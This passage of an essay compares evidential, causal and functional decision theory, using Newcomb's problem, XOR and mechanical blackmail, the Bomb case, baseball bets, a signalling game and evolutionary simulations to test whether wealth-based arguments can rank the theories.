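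This makes Susan's causal beliefs true, but not her belief that smoking and cancer are correlated. If everyone in one group follows EDT and has the same beliefs, they all make the same choice, so smoking and cancer can't be correlated within that group. An evidentialist can object that the experiment makes the beliefs CDT uses true and the one EDT uses false. Greene can answer that he set out to measure effects, but an evidentialist may not think effects are what matter.

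Sjölander (2026) faces the same difficulty in a formal setting in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He ranks each theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it. He assumes that followers of EDT know how smokers and abstainers fare on average, and that followers of CDT know the average effects of smoking. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if a theory affects people only through what they choose.

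Sjölander admits that his assumption about EDT has a "touch of circularity", because the averages that guide people's choices also depend on those choices. His proof uses averages from the actual population. Some people in that population must follow neither EDT nor CDT, or the lesion couldn't affect who smokes. Once the policy-maker has converted everyone to EDT, those averages no longer describe the population.

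The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. By Sjölander's measure, and with the usual payoffs, CDT beats EDT if converting people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points. That could happen if the predictor bases his forecasts only on age and education. Everyone who converted to EDT would one-box, but his forecasts would not change, and people who still thought him reliable would be wrong. If he can detect the conversion, his forecasts stay accurate and EDT wins.

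### The tickle defence

Many evidentialists deny that EDT tells people to abstain. They say that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and that Eve can notice whether she wants to. This reply takes its name from the idea of a "tickle", a feeling that reliably signals the underlying cause. Write S for having the lesion, A for smoking, and T for what Eve has noticed about her desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that a tickle "screens off" the act, which means that

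P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Once Eve knows T, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. EDT then recommends smoking, so agents who follow it do as well as those who follow CDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a signal of this kind, because she can know her own beliefs and desires.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) notes that Eells's reasoning also leads a follower of EDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem, so she gives up the wealth that made EDT attractive. Eells's defence requires a good deal of self-knowledge, but *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* argues that people are not perfectly reliable at identifying their own credences and utilities.

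*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a lesion that gives no tickle. Everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to use a decision rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT, while people without it tend to use one that recommends abstaining. Eve's decision is then the first sign of whether she has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Eells thought that a common cause could not influence which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that people have kept making mistakes about decision theory for decades, despite careful thought.

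In Neal's version, Eve's belief in the correlation is true, but the payoffs are misleading. If everyone with the lesion followed CDT and everyone else followed EDT, CDT's followers would average $11,000 and EDT's $990,000, even though adopting EDT protects nobody from cancer. Neal imagines a non-smoker asking a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can fairly reply that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. In Greene's experiment, both groups would have the lesion equally often, which would remove this confound but also the correlation Eve believed in.

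### A belief that makes itself true

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to test EDT with the cosmic ray problem. Eve can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose she is almost certain that she will choose $1. If she took the $100, the likeliest explanation would be a cosmic ray, so EDT values that act at about $100 − $1,000 = −$900. If she is almost certain that she will choose $100, the reasoning runs the other way:

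| What Eve expects to choose | Value of taking $1 | Value of taking $100 | What EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | −$900 | Taking $1 |
| $100 | −$999 | $100 | Taking $100 |

Eve's expectation comes true in both rows. If she expects to choose $1, she does, and she takes the $100 only if a cosmic ray makes her. Requiring accurate beliefs therefore doesn't settle whether followers of EDT average $1 or $100. Followers of CDT and FDT take the $100 whatever they expect, because choosing it doesn't cause cosmic rays.

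Her expectation does have to be extreme. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, EDT recommends the $1 only if she gives herself less than about a nine-in-a-million chance of choosing the $100 of her own accord. An evidentialist can ask why a sensible person would be so sure of doing something so foolish. But if Eve is that sure, EDT gives her no reason to change her mind, and her choices will keep confirming her expectation.

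Yudkowsky and Soares credit the general point to Wolfgang Spohn, who observed in 1977 that a follower of EDT with the right extreme priors might do anything. If she gives an act zero probability, she cannot use EDT to evaluate it. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT takes both boxes if she is certain that she will two-box, and only one if she is certain that she will one-box. The one-boxer usually ends up far richer, though both follow the same theory.

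Huttegger notes that philosophers disagree about whether people can meaningfully assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. If people cannot, Eve cannot start with the belief that traps her. But EDT would then need a new definition of P(K | A), since the usual one divides by the probability of A.

### Accurate about which population?

Greene wants an agent's credences to match objective chances, which he is willing to treat as the frequencies we would find in repeated trials. It isn't always obvious which trials to count. In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes one forecast for everyone. If most people in the population would one-box, he puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box. Otherwise, he leaves them all empty. Suppose the players know that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice.

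A player who thinks she is typical should be 80% confident that she will choose as the majority does. The expected value under EDT is therefore $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal observes that this happens even though only the one-boxers expect to be rich.

The players' credences match the frequencies across many such populations if half have a one-boxing majority and half a two-boxing majority. One-boxers then average $800,000 overall and two-boxers $201,000. If we told a player which majority her own population had, her choice would give her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes. One-boxers are therefore $599,000 ahead if we match beliefs to the range of populations a player might be in, but $1,000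 behind two-boxers within any one population.

### When slow thinking is part of the test

Greene also controls for limited computing power. If we want to know what an agent should do when she can work everything out, her slowness is a confound, just as a false belief would be. Suppose an elaborate method earns $100 if the agent finishes her calculations and nothing if she runs out of time, while a rule of thumb always earns $80. The elaborate method earns $20 more than the rule of thumb for agents with unlimited computing power, but $20 less on average for people who finish only 60% of the time.

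Someone looking for a theory that busy people can use should prefer the second comparison. For this purpose, Greene treats the agents' limits as conditions of the experiment. The experimenter specifies a set of problems, the agents' abilities and a time limit, then finds which theory does best on a weighted average. The limits matter only for tests of theories, because an act has the same effects however the agent arrived at it. The best act for a slow thinker is therefore also the best for an ideal one.

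Even in an idealised test, we have to say how much the predictor can compute. In "agent simulates predictor", an agent may lose $1,000,000 because it can compute more than the predictor.

### Identical beliefs or accurate ones

In an ordinary experiment, both groups start out alike, so we might want followers of different theories to begin with the same beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, this conflicts with wanting their beliefs to be accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT. If both know themselves well, Carl should be nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, and Eve should be nearly certain that it is full.

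In the dialogue by Gallow, Erica thinks that two people face the same choice only if, among other things, they have the same probabilities. She also says that the million becomes less probable as a player becomes more likely to two-box. By her own standard, two players who know themselves well do not face the same choice, unless only the probabilities conditional on each act have to match. (Weatherson's reply to Ahmed about Newcomb Coin Toss turns on a similar difficulty.)

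With a 99% reliable predictor, these are some of the ways to set the players' credences that the box is full:

| | Eve's credence | Carl's credence | Identical? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows which theory she or he follows | 99% | 1% | No | Yes |
| Each knows this, but we set both credences at 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Neither knows this, and half of all players follow each theory | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

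In the last row, the players all have the same beliefs, and those beliefs are accurate because half of all the boxes are full. But this requires them not to know something they would discover as soon as they began to deliberate.

The $979,000 gap is the same in all three rows because CDT recommends two-boxing whatever Carl's credence is, and EDT recommends one-boxing as long as Eve trusts the predictor and isn't certain what she will do. The rows differ in whether Carl can blame his beliefs for his low payoff. If we set his credence at 50%, he expects $501,000 but averages $11,000, so he can say that we misled him. If his credence is accurate, he expects $11,000 and averages that amount.

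In the version of Death in Damascus where fleeing costs $1, the choice of control also changes the payoffs. Suppose we give Carl and a woman who always stays in Damascus the same 90% credence that they will stay. CDT then recommends fleeing, so Carl pays $1 and dies in Aleppo, while she dies in Damascus without paying. If we let Carl correct his credence as he deliberates, he still dies but loses only about 50 cents on average, so about half of the $1 loss came from the belief we gave him.

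## Which agents belong in the average?

Even when every agent has accurate beliefs, two correct averages can rank the same policies in opposite orders. This can happen if an agent's policy affects what she is likely to observe and one average covers only agents who made a particular observation.

### A letter about termites

The clearest example is XOR blackmail ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two"). Soares and Fallenstein devised the case with a stock-trading AI as the victim, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with a homeowner. She has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a certain letter. He sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

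- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

Suppose the predictor never makes mistakes and she receives the letter, which explains this rule. She can then be sure that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. Paying is much better news, so EDT recommends it. CDT recommends refusing because paying does not get rid of termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because the infestation does not depend on what her decision function outputs.

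Now suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and take 1,000 homeowners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse:

| | Homeowners who would pay | Homeowners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| With termites | 10 people get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each | 10 people get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each |
| Without termites | 990 people get the letter and lose $1,000 each | 990 people get no letter and lose nothing |
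| Average loss among recipients | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among all homeowners | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Among recipients, payers are $999,000 better off than refusers. Among all homeowners, refusers are $990 better off than payers.

The averages conflict because a homeowner's policy helps determine whether she gets a letter. Termites are equally common in both groups, but the letter goes to the payers who don't have them and the refusers who do. Comparing only recipients therefore compares payers with sound houses to refusers with infested ones. A drug trial would have the same flaw if the drug affected who was hospitalized and the researchers looked only at hospital patients.

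Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the charge that EDT manages the news instead of improving the world. Their captive, John, pays for more red lights. Similarly, payers in XOR blackmail get 99 times as many letters as refusers but have just as many termites. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to the customer of a company that warns people the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. Each warning would be less worrying, but the customer would have just as many migraines.

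An evidentialist can reply that the woman holding the letter already has it, so she isn't choosing how many letters to get. She wants to know what her choice indicates about her house. Ahmed compares people's winnings only if they had the same information when they chose, and by that standard the average should include only the recipients.

A correspondent raised a similar objection with Soares in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT. The correspondent suggested that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but paying is best once the letter has come. Soares denies the second part. If she is a payer, either she gets the letter and has no termites, or she has termites and gets no letter. If she is a refuser, either she gets the letter and has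 termites, or she has neither. Her policy determines which pair is possible, but the chance of termites is the same in both. So a policy of paying loses her $1,000 whenever the letter comes, and its only other effect is that the letter comes when she has no termites instead of when she has them.

Soares adds that the predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, half of the refusers who get the letter have termites, so refusers who get it lose $500,000 on average, while payers who get it lose about $1,100. Among all homeowners, however, payers lose about $980 more on average than refusers.

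### How accurate a blackmailer has to be

The letter in XOR blackmail does no harm by itself, so avoiding it is worth nothing. In mechanical blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares also take from Soares and Fallenstein, the agent would be much better off if the letter never came. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and publishes the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

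CDT and EDT both recommend paying when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, she threatens every payer and no refuser, so each payer loses $1,000 and refusers lose nothing.

Now let e be the chance that she mistakes a refuser for a payer, and suppose that she still recognises every payer. The average losses among everyone she considers threatening are:

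Payers: $1,000

Refusers: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better as long as e is below 0.1%, the demand divided by the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09% as an example. Out of 10,000 refusers, nine get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for an average loss of $900. They then say that an FDT agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This appears to be a slip, probably for 0.11%, since refusers would lose only $110 on average at 0.011% but $1,100 at 0.11%.

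The threshold is lower if the blackmailer also mistakes some payers for refusers. If she fails to threaten one payer in ten, payers lose $900 on average, so refusing is better only if e is below 0.09%.

None of this affects the comparison among people who have received the letter. Those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, however rarely the blackmailer makes a mistake. Schwarz thinks this comparison is the one that matters to someone who has been threatened. In his version, she can escape ruin by paying $1 and knows she will never face blackmail again. He thinks she would be insane to refuse. FDT's defenders say that a person who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz answers that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because she has already received it.

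### The bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill pushes this objection further with a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb, which will slowly burn her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

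CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the woman's decision function had output Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, and the predictor would not have placed the bomb.

Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as her life. Among everyone who faces this predictor, people who would take Left despite seeing a bomb lose an average of D/10²⁴, and people who would take Right lose $100. Left is therefore better unless D is more than $10²⁶. But among people who see the bomb, everyone who takes Left burns to death, and everyone who takes Right loses only $100.

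As in mechanical blackmail, the first comparison depends on the error rate. If D were $10 million, Left would be better only if the predictor made fewer than one mistake in 100,000 predictions.

The comparison also depends on what the simulated woman sees, which MacAskill doesn't specify. As one commenter on his essay points out, the conflict disappears if the simulation sees no bomb, so the case is a problem for FDT only if she sees one. If she doesn't, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. Someone with this policy almost always pays nothing, and loses only $100 if the predictor makes a mistake.

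But then a woman who sees the bomb can't be sure she isn't the simulation. The commenter thinks a selfish person would still take Right. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, since the simulation ends when she chooses, and if she is real, taking Left will kill her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is her. Someone replied that before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left. The commenter agreed, but saw no clear answer to a woman who says that she never bound herself and that taking Right is now rational.

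### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent knows which state she is in and what utility each act would bring, she should choose the act with the highest utility. She has no uncertainty to average over. FDT violates this principle in Bomb. Even if, as some people say, nobody should ever be completely certain of an empirical fact, MacAskill thinks a similar principle would hold for someone who is almost certain.

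FDT's defenders reject the principle. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to a gambler's complaint about losing a bet that had excellent odds. But the gambler's bet is over, while the woman looking at the bomb still has to choose. The comparison shows that it was sensible to be someone who would take Left, but it doesn't show that she should take Left now.

A commenter who works at MIRI gives a better analogy, because the loser of the bet still has a choice to make. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she loses, she is supposed to pay $1, but nobody will make her. If she wins, she can collect $2, but only if the predictor predicts that she would have paid after losing. Agents who would pay gain 50 cents on average, and agents who wouldn't gain nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who has just lost should keep her dollar.

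Other commenters appeal to Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which many people reject what the principle recommends. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she honestly promises to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. People who would pay lose about $11,000 on average, and people who wouldn't pay lose $990,000. But among those who reach the city, the ones who don't pay are $1,000 better off. Yudkowsky and Soares note that paying him is equivalent to one-boxing when the boxes are transparent and the million is visible, yet many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. They conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions about such cases much. The difference in intuitions also weakens the hitchhiker as an argument against Guaranteed Payoffs, because the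 intuition that she should pay may come partly from gratitude to a man who saved her life.

Another commenter suspects that Bomb relies on our difficulty in thinking about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Many people would refuse $100 if accepting it carried a one-in-10²⁴ chance of burning to death, and that reluctance has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Following FDT then seems less absurd, but someone who follows it still pays $1,000 when she can see the fine and could pay $100 instead.

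### Averaging before or after the observation

The three main cases follow a pattern, at least when the predictors are accurate enough:

| | Better policy among everyone who faces the predictor | Better policy among those who get the letter or see the bomb | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Refusing | Paying | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail | Refusing | Paying | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
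| Bomb | Left | Right | Right | Right | Left |

FDT's advice matches the average taken before the observation, and EDT's matches the average taken after it. CDT's advice matches the earlier average in XOR blackmail and the later one in Bomb and mechanical blackmail. Critics who accept CDT therefore can't just compare people who have made the same observation, because in XOR blackmail that comparison favors paying. They have to compare people in the same circumstance, which in XOR blackmail includes whether the house has termites. In Bomb and mechanical blackmail, the observation reveals everything in the circumstance that matters, so the two comparisons agree. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't settle XOR blackmail either, since the homeowner doesn't know whether she has termites.

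One argument for averaging before the observation is that it counts everything a policy does, including its effect on who gets threatened. Yudkowsky and Soares add that followers of CDT and EDT would pay to commit in advance to refusing the mechanical blackmailer. If that commitment is rational, they argue, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had made it. They also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner who knew she would follow EDT would pay up to $990 to have the letter stopped in the post, since her average loss would be $10,990 if it could reach her and $10,000 if it couldn't.

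However, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments have force because agents who act this way achieve more utility. These agents achieve more on the average taken before the observation, so someone who doubts that this average should guide a person who has already seen the letter has little reason to accept either argument. She can agree that binding oneself would have been worthwhile but point out that she didn't do it.

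The main argument for averaging after the observation is that the agent has learned something and should use it. MacAskill doesn't see why the woman looking at the bomb should care how she would have done in worlds she isn't in. He adds that EDT and CDT could also do well by such a standard if their defenders could choose the worlds. Demski answers that the problem's description determines which worlds count. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should specify the process that puts agents into it, and that we should judge policies by how they do over that whole process. It follows that two women facing identical bombs at identical prices should act differently if an accurate predictor placed one bomb and a vandal placed the other. Demski accepts this, but many people will count it against his view.

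Averaging before the observation also rewards any trait that deters blackmailers, whether or not it comes from a decision theory. Schwarz points out that a proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay even if he follows CDT, and blackmailers will learn to leave him alone. To credit FDT with deterring blackmailers, we have to compare agents who care about the same things.

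The dispute is about whether possibilities that the agent's evidence has ruled out should still affect what she does, not about the sums. Using either average already assumes an answer. The MIRI commenter, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, admits that counting those possibilities needs justification and that the case for it so far is less compelling than it should be. Schwarz concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove from neutral premises who is right about paying the blackmailer.

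## Does the ranking survive a change of problems or opponents?

Even if everyone agreed on whose payoffs to average, the average would cover only one problem. EDT's followers earn $979,000 more on average than CDT's in Newcomb's problem, but they might earn less in a different problem or against different opponents. Critics of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument have therefore looked for cases where EDT's followers end up poorer.

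### Baseball bets with a perfect predictor

Newcomb Coin Toss is one such case, and the baseball bets are an older one. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, used them to turn the argument from wealth against EDT. A perfect predictor tells each bettor whether she will win, and EDT's followers always back the Red Sox, although the Yankees win 90% of the games. Over 100 typical games, the results are:

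| | Games where the bettor hears she will win | Games where she hears she will lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on the Red Sox | 10 games, winning $2 each | 90 games, losing $1 each | −$70 |
| Betting on the Yankees | 90 games, winning $1 each | 10 games, losing $2 each | $70 |

Arntzenius says that a follower of CDT always bets on the Yankees. He assumes that this bettor, unlike Casey, has no credences about which bet he will make, so he learns nothing from the forecast about who will win.

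Price and Ahmed raise two objections. They argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that she affects the past. To see why it might be incoherent, suppose a bettor hears that she will lose. If she thinks she could still make either bet, she must think that the Red Sox will win if she backs the Yankees, and that the Yankees will win if she backs the Red Sox. The result then seems to depend on her bet, which is hard to reconcile with her belief that the Yankees win 90% of the time whatever she does.

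They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Among bettors who heard the same forecast, those who backed the Red Sox do better by $1 a game. A causalist can answer that how people bet partly determines whether their forecast is favourable, so comparing bettors who heard the same forecast leaves out most of the harm of backing the Red Sox.

Arntzenius's diagnosis is similar. If we divide the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox look better in both. He calls this a bad division because 90% of bets on the Yankees win, but only 10% of bets on the Red Sox do. However, the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem are also correlated with what people choose, and he still thinks a causalist should divide by those contents. He therefore recommends avoiding correlated divisions only in most cases. An evidentialist may wonder why Newcomb's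 problem is an exception. A causalist can reply that the choice of bet helps determine whether the bet wins, while the choice of boxes has no effect on what is in them.

### A case without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein's case of John and the coloured lights has no mysterious predictor. They think this is an advantage over the baseball bets, where it is odd for someone to foresee which bets will win. John only has to know that he would make the same choice each time he saw a red light.

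We can see why EDT recommends paying by counting lights. Take 200 captives who would pay after a red light and 200 who would refuse. In each group, the coin condemns 100 to torture:

| | Red lights seen by captives facing torture | Red lights seen by captives who will go free | Share seen by captives facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |
| Refusers | 180 | 20 | 90% |

If John counts red lights in this way, his credence that he faces torture is 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he refuses.

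Some philosophers think John should count people instead of lights. On their view, when he sees a red light, he learns only that he is someone who sees red at least once. This is true of 118 captives in each group, 99 of whom face torture, so under EDT he would keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by adding a second coin, which makes one of John's two lights bright and the other dim. He then never has the same experience twice, and they argue that all the main views about such cases give the figures 0.867 and 0.9.

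They add that an argument parallel to Price and Ahmed's now counts against EDT. Refusers do better on average than payers, and everyone can foresee this, yet EDT still recommends paying. An evidentialist could again insist on comparing choices made with the same information, since torture follows a smaller share of red lights for payers than for refusers. But this comparison counts some captives twice, and payers look better in it only because they have paid for extra red lights.

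### A signalling game

Weatherson has devised another game in which EDT's followers do worse. A player called Chooser sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. He earns a point if he is right. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are these:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
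| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the coin toss, the demon predicts almost perfectly what Chooser would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. He uses these predictions to infer from her announcement how the coin landed. If he predicted the same announcement for both results, or if she announces something he predicted for neither, he guesses by tossing a coin of his own.

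After heads, every plausible theory recommends Up, because its worst payoff is 40 and Down pays nothing. The theories disagree only after tails, when Chooser's expected payoffs depend on which announcement the demon predicted she would make after tails:

| | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

For example, if he predicted Up and she says Up, he learns nothing and guesses at random, so she gets 34, the average of 40 and 28. If he predicted Down and she says Down, he knows the coin landed tails, and she gets 44.

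Since the demon is almost always right, EDT compares 34 with 44 and recommends Down. Gallow has a version of CDT that compares how much each act gains when the demon has predicted it. Up is better than Down by 12 if he predicted Up, and Down is better than Up by 4 if he predicted Down, so Gallow's theory recommends Up. The average results are:

| | After heads | After tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
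| EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Gallow's version of CDT | 220 | 34 | 127 |

EDT's followers do better than Gallow's after tails, where the theories disagree, but much worse after heads, where everybody says Up. The demon knows that EDT's followers would have said Down after tails, so when one of them says Up, he can tell the coin landed heads. Gallow's followers say Up either way, so the demon has to guess, and half the time he guesses wrong and they get 400.

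If the 400 is replaced with x, both theories still recommend Up after heads as long as x is above 0, and their recommendations after tails don't depend on x. EDT's followers still average 42, while followers of Gallow's theory average (108 + x)/4. The two averages are equal when x is 60. When x is 50, EDT's followers do better, averaging 42 against 39.5, even though both theories recommend the same choices as before.

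Weatherson thinks the game shows what is wrong with judging theories like these by wealth; he isn't arguing that EDT is false. Followers of EDT and of Gallow's theory choose by considering what can still happen from the present on. Comparing their wealth instead tests which theory would have been best to adopt at the beginning, and neither theory evaluates choices that way. Weatherson thinks the game does not stop defenders of FDT from appealing to wealth, though he suspects FDT has other problems.

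Ahmed could restrict the comparison to people who have seen tails, and EDT would then win. He could add that everyone makes the same choice after heads, so the gap of 180 must come from how the demon treats people and not from how well they choose. This defence is reasonable, but it closely resembles what causalists say about the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed also complains that in Newcomb Coin Toss, Eva and Casey have different expectations about their own later choices. That complaint is harder to make here because, as Weatherson points out, players who have seen tails all believe they would have said Up after heads, and they have no later decision to make.

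The game doesn't show that Gallow's theory is right either, because its followers do worse than EDT's in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson concludes that a theory's doing better than another in one problem means little unless the other theory never does better in any other problem.

### Which causal decision theory?

Weatherson thinks CDT is a family of theories, so he compares EDT with one member, Gallow's theory. Theories in the family all recommend an act that is better whatever the demon predicted, such as two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. They disagree when each act is better than the other if the demon predicted it, as in the signalling game after tails.

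Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson have versions of CDT that agree with EDT in such cases, so their followers would say Down and average 42. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either act. In James Joyce's version, the answer depends on how likely Chooser thinks, when she starts deliberating, that she is to say each word. By CDT's usual formula, Up has the higher expected utility if her credence that the demon predicted Up is above 25%. So if two of Joyce's followers start with different expectations, one could average 127 and the other 42.

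A report that "CDT" beats EDT in this game would therefore be misleading. Tests of CDT need to specify which version they use and, in a case like this, what its followers expect to do.

### How to weight the problems

No theory wins everywhere, and adding up wins and losses is a poor way to rank them. Counting the problems each theory wins would be pointless, because philosophers can invent as many as they like. Adding up the payoffs is not much better, because philosophers also choose the stakes. If one unit of utility is worth a dollar, Gallow's followers earn $85 more than EDT's in each signalling game, and would have to play more than 11,500 games to make up for what they lose in a single Newcomb's problem. But one game would have been enough if Weatherson had written 4,000,000 instead of 400 in the payoffs.

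A more practical proposal is to stop looking for a class of fair problems and ask which theory makes the best trade-offs across the problems that people or AI systems will actually face. Each problem would count in proportion to how often it comes up and how much is at stake, so a theory that loses badly in a bizarre game could still be the best one to have.

Nobody knows how often these problems come up. Hardly anyone meets a predictor who is right 99% of the time, but people often form rough impressions of what others will do and treat them accordingly. The total may depend more on whether these everyday encounters count as weak versions of Newcomb's problem, and how weak they are, than on any of the cases above.

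The mix of problems a person faces may also depend on the theory she follows. Someone who would pay a blackmailer is likely to meet more blackmailers than someone who would refuse. If we test both people on the same number of threats, we ignore a benefit of refusing. If we instead give each person the threats she would attract, we credit the refuser for having better opportunities, which is what causalists object to in Newcomb's problem. So a survey of real problems would not end the disagreement, even if someone could carry it out.

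Combining theories might not avoid the trade-off. Suppose one theory does well in problems like "agent simulates predictor", where greater computing power makes an agent poorer, and another does well everywhere else. A combined theory could tell an agent to work out which kind of problem she faces and follow the theory that does better there. But she may not be able to tell in time, and someone could design a problem that punishes followers of the combined theory too. People who prefer to study fair problems can add that they are trying to understand good choice, which is a separate project from building an agent that copes with unfairness.

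### Decision theories in an evolving population

In a simulation, the researcher decides which problems agents face and how often they meet each opponent. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) made FDT agents compete with CDT agents in three games. He left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity.

The first game is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. A third of the 10,000 agents always defect, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. The defectors stand in for CDT agents, since CDT recommends defecting whatever the other player is like. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the opponent's type with 90% accuracy. An FDT agent assumes that another FDT agent who receives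 the same signal will make the same choice. With these payoffs, she cooperates if the signal identifies her opponent as an FDT agent, and defects otherwise.

Topper's calculations for the first generation give these average scores:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
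| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

After every 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%, favouring high scorers. It also changes 0.1% of the agents to a random type, which Topper calls mutation. FDT agents eventually take over.

Against both of the other types, FDT agents do slightly worse than defectors do, because a wrong signal occasionally makes them cooperate when defecting would have earned 3 more points. Their lead comes entirely from meeting one another, so it depends on the makeup of the population. When Topper started with a large majority of CDT agents, FDT agents still took over, but more slowly. Without mutation, they did not take over, and the ratio stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent.

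Topper says that FDT agents begin to cooperate with each other only when the two groups are about equal in size, but under his method they seem to have reason to cooperate even when they are a much smaller share of the population. If a tenth of the population follows FDT and the rest defect, an FDT agent who receives an FDT signal can expect 4.6 points from cooperating and 4 from defecting. The result for a CDT majority may therefore depend on details of the program as well as on the two theories.

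The ranking also depends on how accurate the signal is. When the population starts out split into equal thirds, FDT agents always defect if the signal is at most 60% accurate, so they spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, they start to win. FDT also did well in six runs with random payoffs between 1 and 1,000, as long as the game remained a prisoner's dilemma.

Topper did not include an agent who sends the FDT signal and then defects. If FDT agents kept cooperating after that signal, this impostor would average 9.4 points against them, and they would average 1.3. With enough impostors, FDT agents would presumably stop cooperating and then lose their advantage over CDT agents. EDT agents might also do as well as FDT agents in this game, since cooperating is evidence that a similar opponent will cooperate. The victory over defectors therefore gives little support to FDT in particular.

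The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box always holds 1,000 points. The predictor puts 10,000 in the other if he expects the agent to take only that box when she sees that both are full. If that box is empty, an FDT agent takes the 1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents average 9,910 points and CDT agents average 1,100.

Agents play against the predictor here, not each other, so the population mix doesn't affect anyone's score. Even if everyone starts as a CDT agent, mutation produces a few FDT agents and they soon take over. But this result depends on the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Topper set both at random in six runs, and FDT quickly took over in three of them.

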